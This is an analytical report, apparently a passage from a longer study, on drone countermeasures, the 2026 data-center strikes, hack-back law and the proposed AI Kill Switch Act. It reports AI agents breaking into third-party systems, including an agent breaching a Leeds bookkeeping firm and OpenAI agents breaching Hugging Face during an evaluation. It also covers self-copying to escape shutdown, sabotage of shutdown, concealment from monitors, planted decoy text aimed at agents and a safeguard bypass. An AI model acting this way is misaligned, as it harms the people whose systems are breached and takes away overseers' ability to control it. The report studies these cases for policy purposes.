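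Physical interception has led to different changes. The Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026) links Russia's switch to jet-powered drones to the declining success of its propeller drones. Russia has also fitted some Shaheds with equipment to jam the interceptors chasing them, although an analyst in Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones* thinks the early results are mixed. This jamming now gives Ukraine its own reason to automate its interceptors. Manufacturers are trying, but one of Molloy's interviewees said fully autonomous interceptors "are not there yet".

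Armies would want onboard guidance even without jamming. A radio-controlled drone loses its signal when it flies into a building or underground, and both armies hunt each other's pilots. Skilled pilots also take time to train. LSE IDEAS (2026), a foreign-policy centre at the London School of Economics, cites an estimate that the pilot determines up to 80% of a mission's success. It does not explain the basis for this estimate, but even a much lower figure would suggest that most drones still depend heavily on people.

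According to The Reset's *Drone Wars*, by the British MP Tom Tugendhat, Ukraine intended half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have some form of AI guidance, up from less than 1%. But "some form" could mean only software that takes over for the final approach.

There is therefore fairly good evidence that countermeasures are changing how drones navigate and hold their course toward a target, but only weak evidence for the larger claim that countermeasures are producing machines that decide for themselves what to attack. A drone that loses its control link needs automatic steering, but an army must decide separately to let the software choose targets.

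### Drones that need no link

| Countermeasure | Radio-piloted drone | Fiber-piloted drone | Drone flying without a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming the control link | Often works | No effect on the cable | Nothing to jam |
| Jamming or spoofing satellite navigation | Limited if the pilot can steer by camera | Limited if the pilot can steer by camera | Works if the drone relies on satellites, but not if it navigates by camera |
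| Protocol takeover | Possible if the drone accepts false commands | Not possible by radio | No incoming commands to imitate |
| Tracing the pilot's signal | Possible | The cable gives off no signal | No pilot's signal to trace |
| Guns, nets and interceptors | Work if they can reach the drone | Work if they can reach the drone | Work if they can reach the drone |

Defenders can still use physical force against a drone that navigates by camera without a link, or try to deceive its camera. Smoke might hide the target, and a dummy vehicle might attract the attack. Bad weather can also help. In November 2025, several days of thick fog grounded much of Ukraine's reconnaissance around the city of Pokrovsk and let a Russian column approach. But fog also hides the drone from anyone trying to shoot it down.

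Jamming a drone that can steer itself also stops its owner from calling it off. Suppose a pilot locks such a drone onto a truck, a jammer cuts the link, and a family then walks up to the truck. A simpler drone might have crashed or missed, but this one keeps flying toward the truck, and the pilot can no longer turn it away.

### Harm to aircraft and to people below

Jammers and spoofers affect crewed aircraft as well as drones. Hunt cites an estimate by Benoit Figuet, who runs a tracking service, that interference with satellite navigation affects about 900 flights a day. Some crews hear a "pull up" alarm while flying at a safe height, and some switch it off. Ron Hay, who heads an international federation of pilots' associations, fears that pilots will stop trusting warnings that are sometimes real.

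Jauns.lv's *Janvārī ievērojami sarucis GPS traucējumu skaits Latvijas gaisa telpā* (2026) covers a longer period, using figures from Latvia's air navigation service, which recorded 26 GPS disruptions in 2022 and 1,276 in 2025. In January 2026 it recorded 73, down from 176 in January 2025. Latvia's aviation agency says the disruptions do not endanger flights because crews have other ways to navigate. That may be true of any single flight, but it does not address Hay's concern about how hearing false alarms every week affects pilots.

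EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* cites 36,253 interference events recorded by the UN's civil aviation body over 21 months, and a separate working group's estimate that spoofing affected 41,000 flights in a single month. These global figures are hard to compare because one event may involve many flights. Not all interference is aimed at drones.

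In the worst known case, which involved both jamming and missiles, an Azerbaijan Airlines plane crashed in Kazakhstan in December 2024, killing 38 people. Its pilots had lost satellite navigation and heard warnings to pull up as they tried to land in fog. According to Mondo's *Mape postaju čista fikcija* (2026), the interference prevented them from landing at their planned airport but was not the main cause of the crash. In October 2025 Vladimir Putin acknowledged that Russian air-defense missiles had exploded near the plane, and said Russia had fired them because of Ukrainian drones.

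Falling debris is a more routine danger, but Ukraine's interception totals do not separate people hurt by wreckage from people hurt by drones that got through. In October 2026, Ukraine stopped an average of 157 attack drones a day, and a Shahed carries about 40 kilograms of explosive. An interception counts as a success whether the drone falls in a field or on a block of flats. Defenders can reduce the danger by shooting drones down over open country, but only if they detect them early enough and have somebody in position. Jamming doesn't avoid the problem, because a drone that loses its way still comes down somewhere, possibly in another country.

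## The attacks on data centers in 2026

Long-range drones can also destroy the computers that AI models run on. In 2026 Iran, Russia and Ukraine struck data centers, and the United States or Israel apparently did too. The attackers were states already at war, and none of the reported attacks was meant to stop a rogue agent. But they are the best available evidence on what survives an attack on a data center, who else it harms, and whether the other side retaliates in kind.

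### The sequence of attacks

Iran was the first to attack data centers, in retaliation for an American and Israeli military campaign against it. Iran's targets included Gulf states that host American bases, as Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) recounts. On March 1, Shahed drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates that belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power. A drone strike also damaged an AWS site in Bahrain, though Georgia Tech notes that Iran may not have aimed at it. On March 11, a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit the data center of a state-run bank in Tehran.

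Iran later attacked Amazon in Bahrain again. After a strike on July 21, Iran said the company provided cloud services to American military intelligence, according to iDNES.cz's *Datová centra pod íránskou palbou*. Egypt Independent reported that Iran and the United States had attacked at least five data centers in the Gulf region by early August.

According to Georgia Tech, March 1 was the first time a country deliberately targeted commercial data centers in wartime. This may be too strong, because Russia had hit Ukrainian data centers before, according to 444's summary of the Guardian's reporting, *Internetszolgáltatók és adatközpontok elleni támadásokkal próbálják megbénítani Ukrajna digitális gazdaságát az oroszok* (2026). But Russia had never struck as many in a row as it did that September. A representative of a Ukrainian internet exchange said in The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's latest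 target* that Russia had begun destroying this infrastructure systematically.

In October, Ukraine struck data centers of Yandex, which provides Russians with web search, payments, taxis and deliveries. It then hit a site belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and one serving the social network VKontakte. *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services*, an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, gives the dates of these strikes. Russia's attacks also continued. Sputnik's *Russian Armed Forces Hit 5 Ukrainian Data Centers* (2026) and CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026) list them, but both rely on Russia's Defense Ministry.

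| Date in 2026 | Attacker | Facility | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Iran | Two AWS sites in the UAE; one in Bahrain damaged | Structural damage and loss of power | Help Net Security, Georgia Tech |
| March 11 | US or Israel, apparently | Bank Sepah, Tehran | Missile hit | Georgia Tech |
| April 1 | Iran | AWS, Bahrain | AWS lost a second part of its Bahrain region that month | Georgia Tech, Help Net Security |
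| July 21 | Iran | AWS, Bahrain | Damage unknown | iDNES.cz |
| September 23–24 | Russia | New-Telco, United DC and other Kyiv sites | Internet problems for about 100,000 households | The Kyiv Independent |
| September 25 | Russia | Datagroup, Kyiv | Four people killed | 444 |
| October 8, 9 and 11 | Ukraine | Yandex sites in Sasovo, Kaluga and Vladimir | Days of failed services; serious damage | Boston 25 News |
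| October 14 | Ukraine | Sberbank, Balakovo | Damage unknown | Boston 25 News |
| October 18 | Ukraine | Site serving VKontakte, St Petersburg | Damage unknown | Boston 25 News |
| October | Russia | Five Ukrainian data centers | Six strikes, by Russia's account | Sputnik |
| December 2 | Russia | Data center in Dnipro | Damage unknown | CNews |

The Sberbank strike may have had less effect than its place in the list suggests. The site was still under construction, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, and a senior Sberbank executive said the attack had not affected operations.

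### What Amazon's customers lost

AWS groups its data centers into regions, each divided into "availability zones" of one or more data centers. A customer who uses several zones can normally keep operating when one of them fails. On September 15, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in one of the UAE region's three zones, or data held only in the Bahrain region. It was still working on the other two UAE zones.

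AWS lost access to its whole Bahrain region because the damage covered several zones and exceeded what its backup arrangements could withstand. Several news accounts understate this by describing only a loss at two facilities.

After AWS lost one Bahrain zone in March, it advised customers to move their work to other regions, and most did so before a second zone failed in April, according to a Reuters report in The Times of Israel, *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. The remaining customers could no longer move their work. MongoDB, a company that runs databases for customers on AWS, warned in *Impaired Cluster Operations* that it could neither move nor back up anything still in Bahrain.

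In the UAE, too, most customers resumed operations in other regions, either from backups or by copying data they could still reach, according to Amazon's notice, reproduced in StatusGator's *Amazon Web Services Region Availability*. Amazon gave no figure, and it has an interest in reassuring its customers. But its admission that some data is permanently lost is credible because it harms the company's reputation.

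On September 23, Russia destroyed the Kyiv data center used by MiroHost, a company that hosts websites. Stokel-Walker reports in *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?* that only about one customer in 20 was affected, because MiroHost had already reserved computing capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia.

### What Yandex lost

Yandex had practiced for an accident that disabled one of its six data centers, but Ukraine hit three in four days. The company still restored most of its main cloud services within days by shifting work to its other sites in Russia. Some personal data may have been lost. Hospodářské noviny's *Rusové ztrácejí přístup k úložištím, e-mailům i mapám, kolabují služby* reports that a man in Yekaterinburg complained he could no longer open some of his family photographs. He said this within a week of the strikes, and Yandex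 may have recovered the photographs since.

The computers used to develop AI will be much harder to replace. The three Yandex sites held the company's three supercomputers, which use Nvidia A100 chips. Two were at Sasovo, including the most powerful, which had ranked 19th in the world. Russia can't easily buy more of these chips because of sanctions and worldwide demand. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) adds that the country's AI industry was already short of chips and electricity.

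Estimates of the delay vary widely, partly because Yandex has not disclosed the damage. Sources for the Russian newspaper Kommersant expected replacement equipment to take up to six months to arrive, while an internet specialist quoted in Fakti.bg's *Yandex attacks* said that building a new data center takes two to three years. Mikhail Klimarev, who heads a group that campaigns against Russian internet controls, doubted that Yandex could ever repair everything, though he was judging from outside the company. Satellite images show serious damage to the buildings, but not how many chips still work.

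### An AI system with copies elsewhere

Destroying a data center destroys only the weights, files and programs stored there. An AI system, like the files and programs of Amazon's customers, would survive only if a copy existed somewhere else.

Suppose a system has copies at ten sites, and each strike has a 90% chance of destroying the copy at its target. If the strikes are independent, the chance of destroying all ten copies is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. That assumes the attacker knows about all ten sites. If it knows about only nine, the chance is zero, but the strikes still do a great deal of damage.

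The speed of an attack also matters. AWS customers in Bahrain had several weeks between the loss of the first zone and the second, and most used the time to leave. A system able to copy itself to other machines could also escape if an attacker struck one site at a time. But the customers had paid accounts, and AWS helped them move. A rogue agent would have to rent or steal its next computer without such help, and Skynet's operators had equipped their agent to do that.

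A copy of a large model's weights is also useless without enough suitable chips to run it, and training a better model takes many more. Yandex's losses therefore suggest that strikes could delay an AI project by months even if every file survived. Such strikes would do little to the agent that attacked the bookkeeping firm in Leeds, because it could start again on another rented server.

Strikes also encourage their victims to disperse their data centers. By November, Russian companies were looking for backup sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Drone Strikes Send Russian Companies Searching for Data Centers Abroad*. The UAE is considering dispersing a large AI data center project and putting parts of it underground. An attacker that wanted to destroy the remaining data centers would then have to find more targets, some in countries that had taken no part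 in the war.

### Effects on civilians

Ukraine's strikes on Yandex disrupted daily life across Russia. NDTV's *Ukraine Strike On 'Russian Google' Leaves Millions With No Access To Money* relays NBC News interviews with people who depended on the company. Irina, a blogger in St Petersburg, went four days without access to her money. Her rent was due when the outages began, and she could not buy food for her small child. Other Russians struggled to enter their homes because their digital keys had stopped working, and taxi drivers could not withdraw their earnings.

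The headline's figure of "millions" is much less certain than the individual stories. NBC found three people who had been locked out of their money for days, and the article gives no count of the others. Yandex said its customers' funds were safe.

The disruption also affected services not usually associated with a search company. Arbitration courts reportedly canceled or postponed hearings. Sinocare, whose products let people with diabetes monitor their blood sugar online, reported problems. Users in Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan, Armenia, Belarus and Serbia also had trouble, although none of those countries was the target.

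Russia's September attacks in Ukraine interrupted internet access and television. They also affected the systems that warn people of incoming missiles and drones, according to Realtid's *Datacenter är Rysslands nya mål i Ukraina*. Attacks on data centers could therefore make later missile and drone strikes deadlier, though no report establishes that anyone died because a warning failed.

About 100,000 households in and around Kyiv had temporary internet problems, a much smaller disruption than in Russia. Ukraine's network is fairly decentralized, and the country keeps some critical data in allied European states. Russia requires companies to store data inside the country, and many Russians rely on Yandex for several services. The harm to civilians thus depended at least as much on earlier decisions about where to keep data as on how many buildings were hit.

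### Whether data centers are lawful targets

Kubo Mačák, an expert on the law of armed conflict, says in mitk.am's *Ինչու են տվյալների կենտրոնների վրա Ուկրաինայի կողմից հարվածները իրական խնդիր Ռուսաստանի* (2026) that a data center is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. He thinks a site that stores military intelligence or runs military AI tools might qualify.

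A data center can meet both conditions while also running a food-delivery app. The attacker must then consider proportionality, the rule against attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. The treaty wording covers deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects. Lawyers disagree about whether lost data or a frozen payment app counts as damage, which makes the rule hard to apply to Yandex.

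All three attackers claimed a military purpose. Russia said New-Telco handled internet traffic for Ukraine's Defense Ministry and United DC served its security agencies. The Kyiv Independent could not verify either claim, and Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, called the sites critical civilian infrastructure. Ukraine meant its strikes to disrupt Russian military planning and communications. Joseph Jarnecki of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense research group, thinks strikes on data centers of this kind probably break the law.

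*جنگ بر سر قدرت پردازش*, published by the Iranian news agency Mehr News, accepts that an attacker must examine each site's actual role in military operations. It then calls Iran's attacks legitimate without giving evidence of that role for the buildings Iran hit. Amazon has contracts with the American government, but these contracts do not show what ran on a particular server in Bahrain.

Outsiders can rarely settle the question, because armies and cloud companies seldom reveal where they store military data. Even a well-informed attacker may be unable to publish what it knows without exposing its sources. The legal status of data center staff is also uncertain. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), raises but does not settle the question of whether keeping a partly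 military data center running could count as direct participation.

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which binds both Russia and Ukraine, forbids reprisals against civilian objects. To be lawful targets, the Yandex sites therefore had to qualify as military objectives in their own right, whatever Russia had done in Kyiv. These rules also apply only in armed conflict, so the data center in Rotterdam did not become a military objective just because an agent there was stealing tax records from a bookkeeper.

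### Retaliation in kind

The order of events supports Ukraine's description of its strikes as retaliation. A Russian attack damaged an important Kyiv data center on July 2. Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026) cites media reports that Russia's concentrated campaign began in mid-September. The heavy strikes on Kyiv followed on September 23, and Ukraine hit Sasovo 15 days later. President Zelenskyy said in a speech that Ukraine was returning Russia's strikes, and an unnamed senior official described the operation similarly.

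The United States was also pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian energy infrastructure, which made data centers a convenient new target. Keir Giles of Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, sees the strikes as part of a longer effort to make ordinary Russians feel the war, according to Journal de l'Économie's *Des Russes privés de leurs comptes bancaires et appartements*. Ukraine was already bombing refineries and warehouses and would probably have attacked something in Russia that week anyway, so Russia's strikes explain its choice of data centers better than its decision to attack.

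Both countries attacked data centers, but the response was disproportionate. Ukraine's first three targets included half of Yandex's data centers and all of the company's supercomputers.

Russia did not stop after Ukraine retaliated. It claimed to have hit five Ukrainian data centers in October and another in November, according to Fakti.bg's *Moscow Reports Strikes on Oil Facilities and a Data Center in Ukraine*. Ukraine's attacks did not necessarily provoke these later strikes, because Russia had begun its campaign before them and may simply have continued it. But the later strikes are evidence that one damaging reply was not enough to deter Russia.

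The Gulf war offers weaker evidence. Iran answered a bombing campaign by hitting an American company's buildings in two other countries, so its first attacks were retaliation but not in kind. The United States and Israel were already bombing Iran when a missile hit the Tehran bank's data center ten days later. That strike looks like retaliation in kind, but the timing alone does not establish why they would have chosen that building.

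In both wars, the governments had already accepted the consequences of attacking each other. A state that struck a rival's AI facilities in peacetime, as some strategists have proposed, would be starting the fighting, and its rival would have to decide whether to retaliate. The Gulf's data centers may be attacked again. In October, Iran's security chief warned that they and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if the fighting resumed.

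## What the law allows individuals, firms and government agencies to do

In peacetime, ordinary criminal and civil law determines who may deceive, hack or destroy somebody else's machine. It allows private people and companies much less freedom than the police, and even the police usually need a judge's approval or authority under a specific statute.

### Individuals facing a physical machine

*Self-Defense Against Robots and Drones* (Froomkin and Colangelo, 2015) examines how American common law, the rules judges have built up case by case, applies to a person who damages a threatening robot. Most of these rules depend on what is reasonable. A person may act on a mistaken fear if a reasonable person in the same position would have shared it. Such mistakes are likely with robots because a bystander can rarely tell whether a drone is carrying a camera, a parcel or a weapon. Froomkin and Colangelo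 say on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy that their suggestions apply to both autonomous and remote-controlled robots.

The response also has to be proportionate. As Froomkin explains in GE's *Robot law preventing serious and subtle threats*, self-defense is a privilege, meaning a defense against an otherwise valid claim for damaging property. A person has to judge in a moment what a drone is worth and what harm it might do, and may damage it only if the two are roughly comparable. A homeowner should therefore let a $1,500 drone break a $200 window and then bill its owner. Froomkin points out the odd result that people have less right to damage a drone the more expensive it looks.

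The comparison of values matters when only property is at risk. If a drone is flying at somebody's face, its price hardly matters, because the law puts human safety above property. A machine has no safety of its own for the law to protect, so a homeowner who wrecks a robot for stealing a bicycle has damaged only property, whereas shooting a human thief may lead to prison for the injury.

Spying is a harder case. Froomkin and Colangelo argue that people should have fairly broad freedom to defend their privacy, because a drone will be gone long before a court can act and its recordings may do lasting harm. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in Stanford CIS's *Can you shoot down a drone on your land?*, is more cautious. He says the law generally discourages self-help, and that there would probably need to be a physical threat to somebody, or perhaps to property, before a person could destroy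 a drone without legal risk. The two positions are partly compatible, because Calo is predicting what courts will do, while Froomkin and Colangelo are also proposing what courts should do.

According to the University of Miami School of Law, “Self-Defense Against Robots” by A. Michael Froomkin and Zak Colangelo identifies seven problems in current law, all of which come from uncertainty, usually about what a robot can or will do. Its proposed remedies include lights and markings that show what a robot can do, serial numbers that identify its owner, and a ban on arming robots. American aviation rules have since adopted part of this by requiring most drones to broadcast an identifying number and their location, although only the authorities can look up the owner.

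Courts have not settled the privacy question. In July 2015 William Merideth of Hillview, Kentucky, used a shotgun to bring down a drone that he said was hovering over his property while his daughters were outside. David Boggs, who owned the drone, said it had been about 200 feet up. Merideth faced charges of criminal mischief and wanton endangerment. After witnesses described the drone as flying below the treetops, a county judge dismissed the charges that October and said Merideth had a right to shoot.

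Boggs then sued in federal court for $1,500 and a declaration that the drone had been in federally controlled airspace. In *Boggs v. Merideth* (2017), the court dismissed the suit without deciding who was right. It held that damage to a drone is a matter for state courts, and that federal aviation law would come up only if Merideth argued that the drone had been trespassing.

In *Joe v. McBay*, a small-claims court in California sided with the drone's owner, finding that Mr. McBay had acted unreasonably in having his son shoot the drone down, whether or not it was over his property. Froomkin and Colangelo think the location should matter, because a landowner cannot claim trespass if the drone never crossed the boundary. Neither local ruling binds other courts. A shooter also risks federal prosecution, because the Federal Aviation Administration counts drones as aircraft, and destroying an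 aircraft carries up to 20 years in prison.

Attacks on robotaxis are easier to judge. In February 2024 a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown smashed and burned an empty car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. In June 2025 people burned several more in Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids. The cars were not threatening anyone, so the attackers could not plead self-defense against charges such as arson and vandalism. San Francisco prosecutors charged one person with 17 counts of felony vandalism for allegedly slashing the tires of 17 Waymo cars in June 2024. Waymo sued the same person for the damage.

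The law treats attacks on autonomous vehicles much more strictly when somebody is inside. In 2018, police in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo was testing its cars with a safety driver at the wheel, arrested a man on suspicion of aggravated assault for pointing a revolver at one of the cars. Another local man, whose Jeep had repeatedly been driven at Waymo's vans, received only a warning.

A bystander who damaged a robotaxi in a real emergency would have a good defense. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another driver had knocked her into its path. If somebody had smashed the car to stop it, most courts would have excused the damage, whatever the car was worth.

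### Decoys and hack-back by companies

A company under attack from software has no equivalent right of self-defense. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to enter someone else's computer without authorization, or to damage one deliberately by sending it code or commands. The Act exempts authorized police and intelligence work but not victims. A company that breaks into the machine attacking it therefore risks committing the same offense as its attacker, and the machine's owner may be able to sue the company.

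Decoys, such as fake files on a company's own network, are generally lawful because they involve nobody else's computer. Under wiretapping law, the company can usually record what an intruder sends to its decoy because it is a party to the exchange. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 similarly let companies defend their own systems, but not with measures that substantially harmed another party's system or gave them unauthorized access to it.

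Planted text that takes effect on the attacker's machine is harder to classify. If a decoy file contains an instruction for an agent to stop, the company has only sent a file the agent requested and has gained no access. If the text gets the agent to open a remote connection, as in Mantis's active mode, the company gains control of a machine without its owner's consent. The company would be unwise to rely on the argument that the owner's own agent opened the connection, because a fraudster who tricks an employee into giving up a password could argue much the same.

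The Leeds firm would have the same difficulty, because Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has no self-defense exception for victims either. Breaking into a server in Rotterdam would probably violate Dutch law as well.

Supporters of private hack-back argue that the law stops victims from acting just when action would do the most good. Police rarely respond to a break-in within hours, and can do little about a criminal whose government will not extradite him. Large security companies often have better tools and more specialists than the police. AI agents strengthen this argument because they work so fast. The most defensible proposal would let only licensed companies act, and only to interrupt an attack in progress or delete a client's stolen files. They would have to notify the authorities first and pay for any mistake.

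Even this proposal depends on finding the right machine quickly, and a counterattack on the Hugging Face agents would have hit another of their victims. Money might compensate a small business for losing its server for a day, but not a hospital patient whose treatment depended on a server. A counterattack can also destroy evidence that the police need.

Foreign retaliation is the hardest problem to solve by licensing, because a US license has no force in the country where the server is. The company's employees could face prosecution there. The foreign government might also suspect the United States of taking part in the intrusion, and if the original attacker worked for that government, it might retaliate against unrelated American targets.

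These dangers are smaller when a company only deletes its own files from a machine it has identified with confidence. The benefits are also smaller, because the thief may have copied the files elsewhere within seconds.

Congress has discussed hack-back for years without legalizing it. The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, which House members introduced in 2017 and again in 2019, would have protected victims from prosecution if they entered an attacker's computer to identify the attacker, disrupt the attack or destroy stolen files. They would have had to notify the FBI first, and the owners of damaged computers could still have sued them. In August 2025 a House member introduced the Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act, which would allow the president to license private operators to act against foreign cybercriminals. It borrows from the letters of marque that once let private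 ships attack a country's enemies. The bill will lapse in January 2027 if Congress has not passed it. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the White House promised companies incentives to disrupt hostile networks, but it cannot suspend a criminal statute through a strategy.

Companies can lawfully disrupt an attacker without hacking back by asking a judge for a court order. In May 2025 Microsoft used a federal court order to seize or block about 2,300 web domains that supported Lumma, a program for stealing passwords. Microsoft had found Lumma on more than 394,000 Windows computers in the previous two months. The order cut the thieves off from those computers without Microsoft breaking into any computers itself. This approach is slower than hacking back and works only if the attacker depends on a service within the court's jurisdiction, but a judge checks the target first.

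### Government powers over infected computers and drones

The FBI can enter and change a private computer without its owner's consent if a judge issues a warrant. Since December 2016, Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure has allowed one magistrate judge to authorize remote searches of hacked computers in five or more judicial districts. The FBI has used this rule to delete malware from computers whose owners had done nothing wrong and often did not know about the infection.

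In one such case, hackers whom the Justice Department linked to the Chinese government had infected Windows computers with PlugX, a program for controlling machines remotely and stealing files. The infected computers contacted a fixed internet address to receive commands. French police and a French security company, Sekoia, had access to that address and used it to send a command, built into PlugX, that made the program delete itself. The FBI tested the command to make sure it did not affect the computers' normal functions, then obtained the first of nine warrants in August 2024. By January 2025 it had removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers in the United States. Internet providers then notified the owners on the FBI's behalf.

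PlugX was unusually easy to remove, because it accepted commands from whoever controlled one address and could delete itself cleanly, though deleting it did not protect the computers from reinfection. An AI agent may have no self-delete command, and its files may be mixed with those of an innocent customer. If the agent runs on a rented server in the United States, investigators would do better to get an order against the hosting company, which can switch the server off.

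These warrants covered only computers in the United States. Japan has given its agencies wider powers. In May 2025 its parliament passed an active cyber defense law that allows police to enter and disable servers used in serious attacks, including servers abroad. The armed forces can do so when an attack is especially sophisticated and a foreign state appears to be behind it. An independent commission must normally approve each operation in advance, but in an emergency officials can act first and report afterward. The law takes effect in stages through 2027. An operation to disable a server in Rotterdam could be lawful in Japan and still violate Dutch sovereignty.

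Government agencies also need special permission to stop drones. Jamming a drone or taking over its controls can violate laws against destroying aircraft, intercepting communications and hacking, so Congress has exempted certain agencies from these laws. A 2018 law allows the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice to track, seize or destroy drones that threaten certain facilities and events. Separate laws cover military bases and nuclear sites. In December 2025 Congress extended similar powers to state and local police and prison officers, if they complete federal training and use approved equipment. The owner of a stadium or factory has no such exemption, and federal law bans the private use of jammers.

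### The AI Kill Switch Act

The US government has already taken a leading AI model offline, apparently without intending to. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month.

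The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) would give the government a direct and more precise power. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. It covers AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, but only if the company offers the system to outsiders through a hosted service or something similar and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

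The bill would not cover a company that used a powerful model only for its own work, or a criminal who ran a public model on his own machines. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions within 90 days and every year after that, so officials could close some of these gaps. Even then, an order would not work against an operator whom nobody can find.

Covered companies would have to keep the ability to stop a model from answering requests, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut down the whole system. As Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains, the government would not get its own switch or access to the companies' servers. The department would also have to consider requiring milder options, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving the services that depend on it to an earlier version. For the Leeds firm,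 the most useful power would be suspending a single account, which would not affect the vendor's other customers.

A company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after learning of it. The term includes:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a system down, or interference with it;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
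- the system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

If the secretary of homeland security determined that a covered incident had occurred, the secretary could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown, after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. The company would have to act as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where possible and confirm that it had obeyed, which federal officials would then check. Within 48 hours, the company could ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also petition a federal appeals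 court within 60 days of the order.

Penalties would be up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. At the higher rate, 25 days of defiance would cost $500 million, a full year's revenue from the system for a company that barely met the revenue threshold. A company earning $50 billion a year would lose 1% of its revenue, and might accept that to keep its main product running.

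The announcement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". Under the bill's text, the power would apply only after an incident had occurred, but concealment or loss of control would count as an incident even if nobody were harmed.

The definition of loss of control may not fit the most common kind of accident. When the Toronto company's agent broke into the firm in Leeds, it was still pursuing its assigned goal, and only its method was unauthorized. The bill lists several examples of loss of control, including a system that ignores instructions in a "high-stakes context", but officials would have to interpret these examples very broadly to cover a bookkeeper's client portal.

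### Whether the bill would cover the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI acknowledged the Hugging Face breach two days before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, but the breach might not have counted as a covered incident. The bill's definition includes only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses). OpenAI said in a statement quoted by Roll Call that the breach occurred "during an internal evaluation".

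OpenAI could argue that everything its agents did was part of a structured test. The government could reply that the test ended when the agents left OpenAI's network and broke into a third party's servers. The bill's definition of red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment supports the government. But the bill does not define "structured testing" or require it to take place in a controlled environment, so OpenAI could rely on that phrase instead.

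A second obstacle is that the bill may not cover the models involved in the breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, whereas the breach involved a model OpenAI had not released. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved and might have qualified if its revenue was high enough. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* concludes that an identical event would not appear to trigger the emergency power, while Broadband Breakfast treats the question as open. The bill's current text favours Tom's Hardware's reading, though a court could reasonably disagree.

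Some exclusion is justified because developers deliberately test whether models will resist shutdown or hide their actions, and a company that had to report every such result to the government might run fewer tests. Congress could keep the exclusion but specify that it ends when a model enters a computer whose owner has not agreed to take part in the test.

A shutdown order would have come too late to stop this breach, because the intrusion had ended about a week before OpenAI announced its role. An order could still have stopped the same models from attacking others.

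### Rival bills and their chances

John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, has proposed a simpler measure, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require developers of advanced models to install a shutdown mechanism, but the developers would decide when to use it. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Kennedy asked the Senate on September 16 to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a faster procedure that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that such a broad requirement might cover search engines and software that checks drug prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead, but Kennedy refused because another study could mean further delay.

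Kennedy's version would help when a company wants to stop its model but has not built a way to do it. It would not help if the company underestimates the danger or does not want to lose the income. The AI Kill Switch Act addresses that case, but Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* of economic harm if a switch is used too aggressively or without clear standards.

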